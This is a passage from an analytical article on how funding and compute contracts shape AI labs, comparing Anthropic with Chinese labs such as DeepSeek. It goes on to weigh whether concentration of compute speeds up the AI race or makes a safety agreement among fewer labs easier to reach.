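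For an independent lab, the kind of money seems to matter. Radical Ventures argues that labs are now short of guaranteed compute rather than capital, so a lab with a long-term supply contract could outpace a richer rival. Anthropic's third-quarter results give this some support. It used $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. Paying 12% less for that capacity would have avoided its $567 million operating loss.

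But suppliers choose their partners too. Amazon and Google backed Anthropic when it already had well-known researchers and a promising model. The labs they chose would probably do better than average even if the suppliers' money were no more useful than anyone else's.

### Chinese labs have less of both

DeepSeek raised about $23 billion in its two funding rounds of 2026. That would have covered Anthropic's compute bill for about seven months at the third quarter's rate. Smaller Chinese labs such as MiniMax and Z.ai have much less money.

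Some Chinese labs belong to rich companies, as Google DeepMind does. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, pledged in 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years on cloud and AI infrastructure. The Chinese state also plays a larger part in funding, as in DeepSeek's second round, while the leading American labs have raised nearly all their money privately.

Money buys less compute in China, because American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder considered these limits a bigger problem than funding. They have given Chinese labs a strong reason to learn to use compute efficiently, which may help explain why their models are only a few months behind American ones.

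### A faster race, or fewer parties to an agreement?

A few companies hold a growing share of the money and compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculated that if they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

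OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of the $1.57 trillion of signed compute contracts in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026). That total includes contracts at their full value, even some that the labs can cancel.

Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the two labs to control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He thinks they will take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027. Half of new capacity wouldn't be enough to give them most of the total, so his forecast requires their share of new capacity to keep rising after that.

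Funding on this scale could speed up the race to build advanced AI. A lab that has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars needs sales to match, and most of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, quotes the company's warning to investors that "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". Anthropic's suppliers have also tied some of their funding to its growth. Part of Google's further $20 billion depends on Anthropic's revenue, and Amazon's further $15 billion depends on how much compute capacity Anthropic takes on. Anthropic would get this money later, or not at all, if it slowed down.

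More compute also lets AI do much of the research itself sooner. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI.

A lab with plenty of cash, however, can afford to wait. After its listing and private share sale, Anthropic had more than three times as much cash as it owed for the following year. Less than two weeks after the listing, it delayed its next training run. Delaying would have been much harder for a lab with the same bills and almost no cash. The danger is greatest if a lab spends its reserves and still has years of fixed payments ahead.

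Concentration might also make it easier to agree on a slower pace. Suppose a safety agreement fails if any lab breaks it, and each lab has a 90% chance of complying. The agreement then has a 73% chance of holding with three labs, but only a 28% chance with twelve. Inspectors would also have fewer sites to visit, and governments could ask the handful of companies that own most of the compute to help enforce the rules.

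That calculation assumes that each lab is as trustworthy in a small group as in a large one. A lab might be less trustworthy in a small group, because cheating in a group of three could gain it a bigger lead than cheating in a group of twelve. Competition law may also be an obstacle, since regulators usually object when the leading companies in a market agree to hold back. And the cloud companies would be reluctant enforcers because they profit from selling more compute.

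The argument from small numbers also omits the labs just behind the leaders. If open-weight models are still about four months behind, their developers could match today's best models within months of the leaders stopping. They might take longer, because they rely partly on copying and would have nothing new to copy. But a pause of more than a few months would probably require the Chinese labs to join, even if few American companies could afford to lead.
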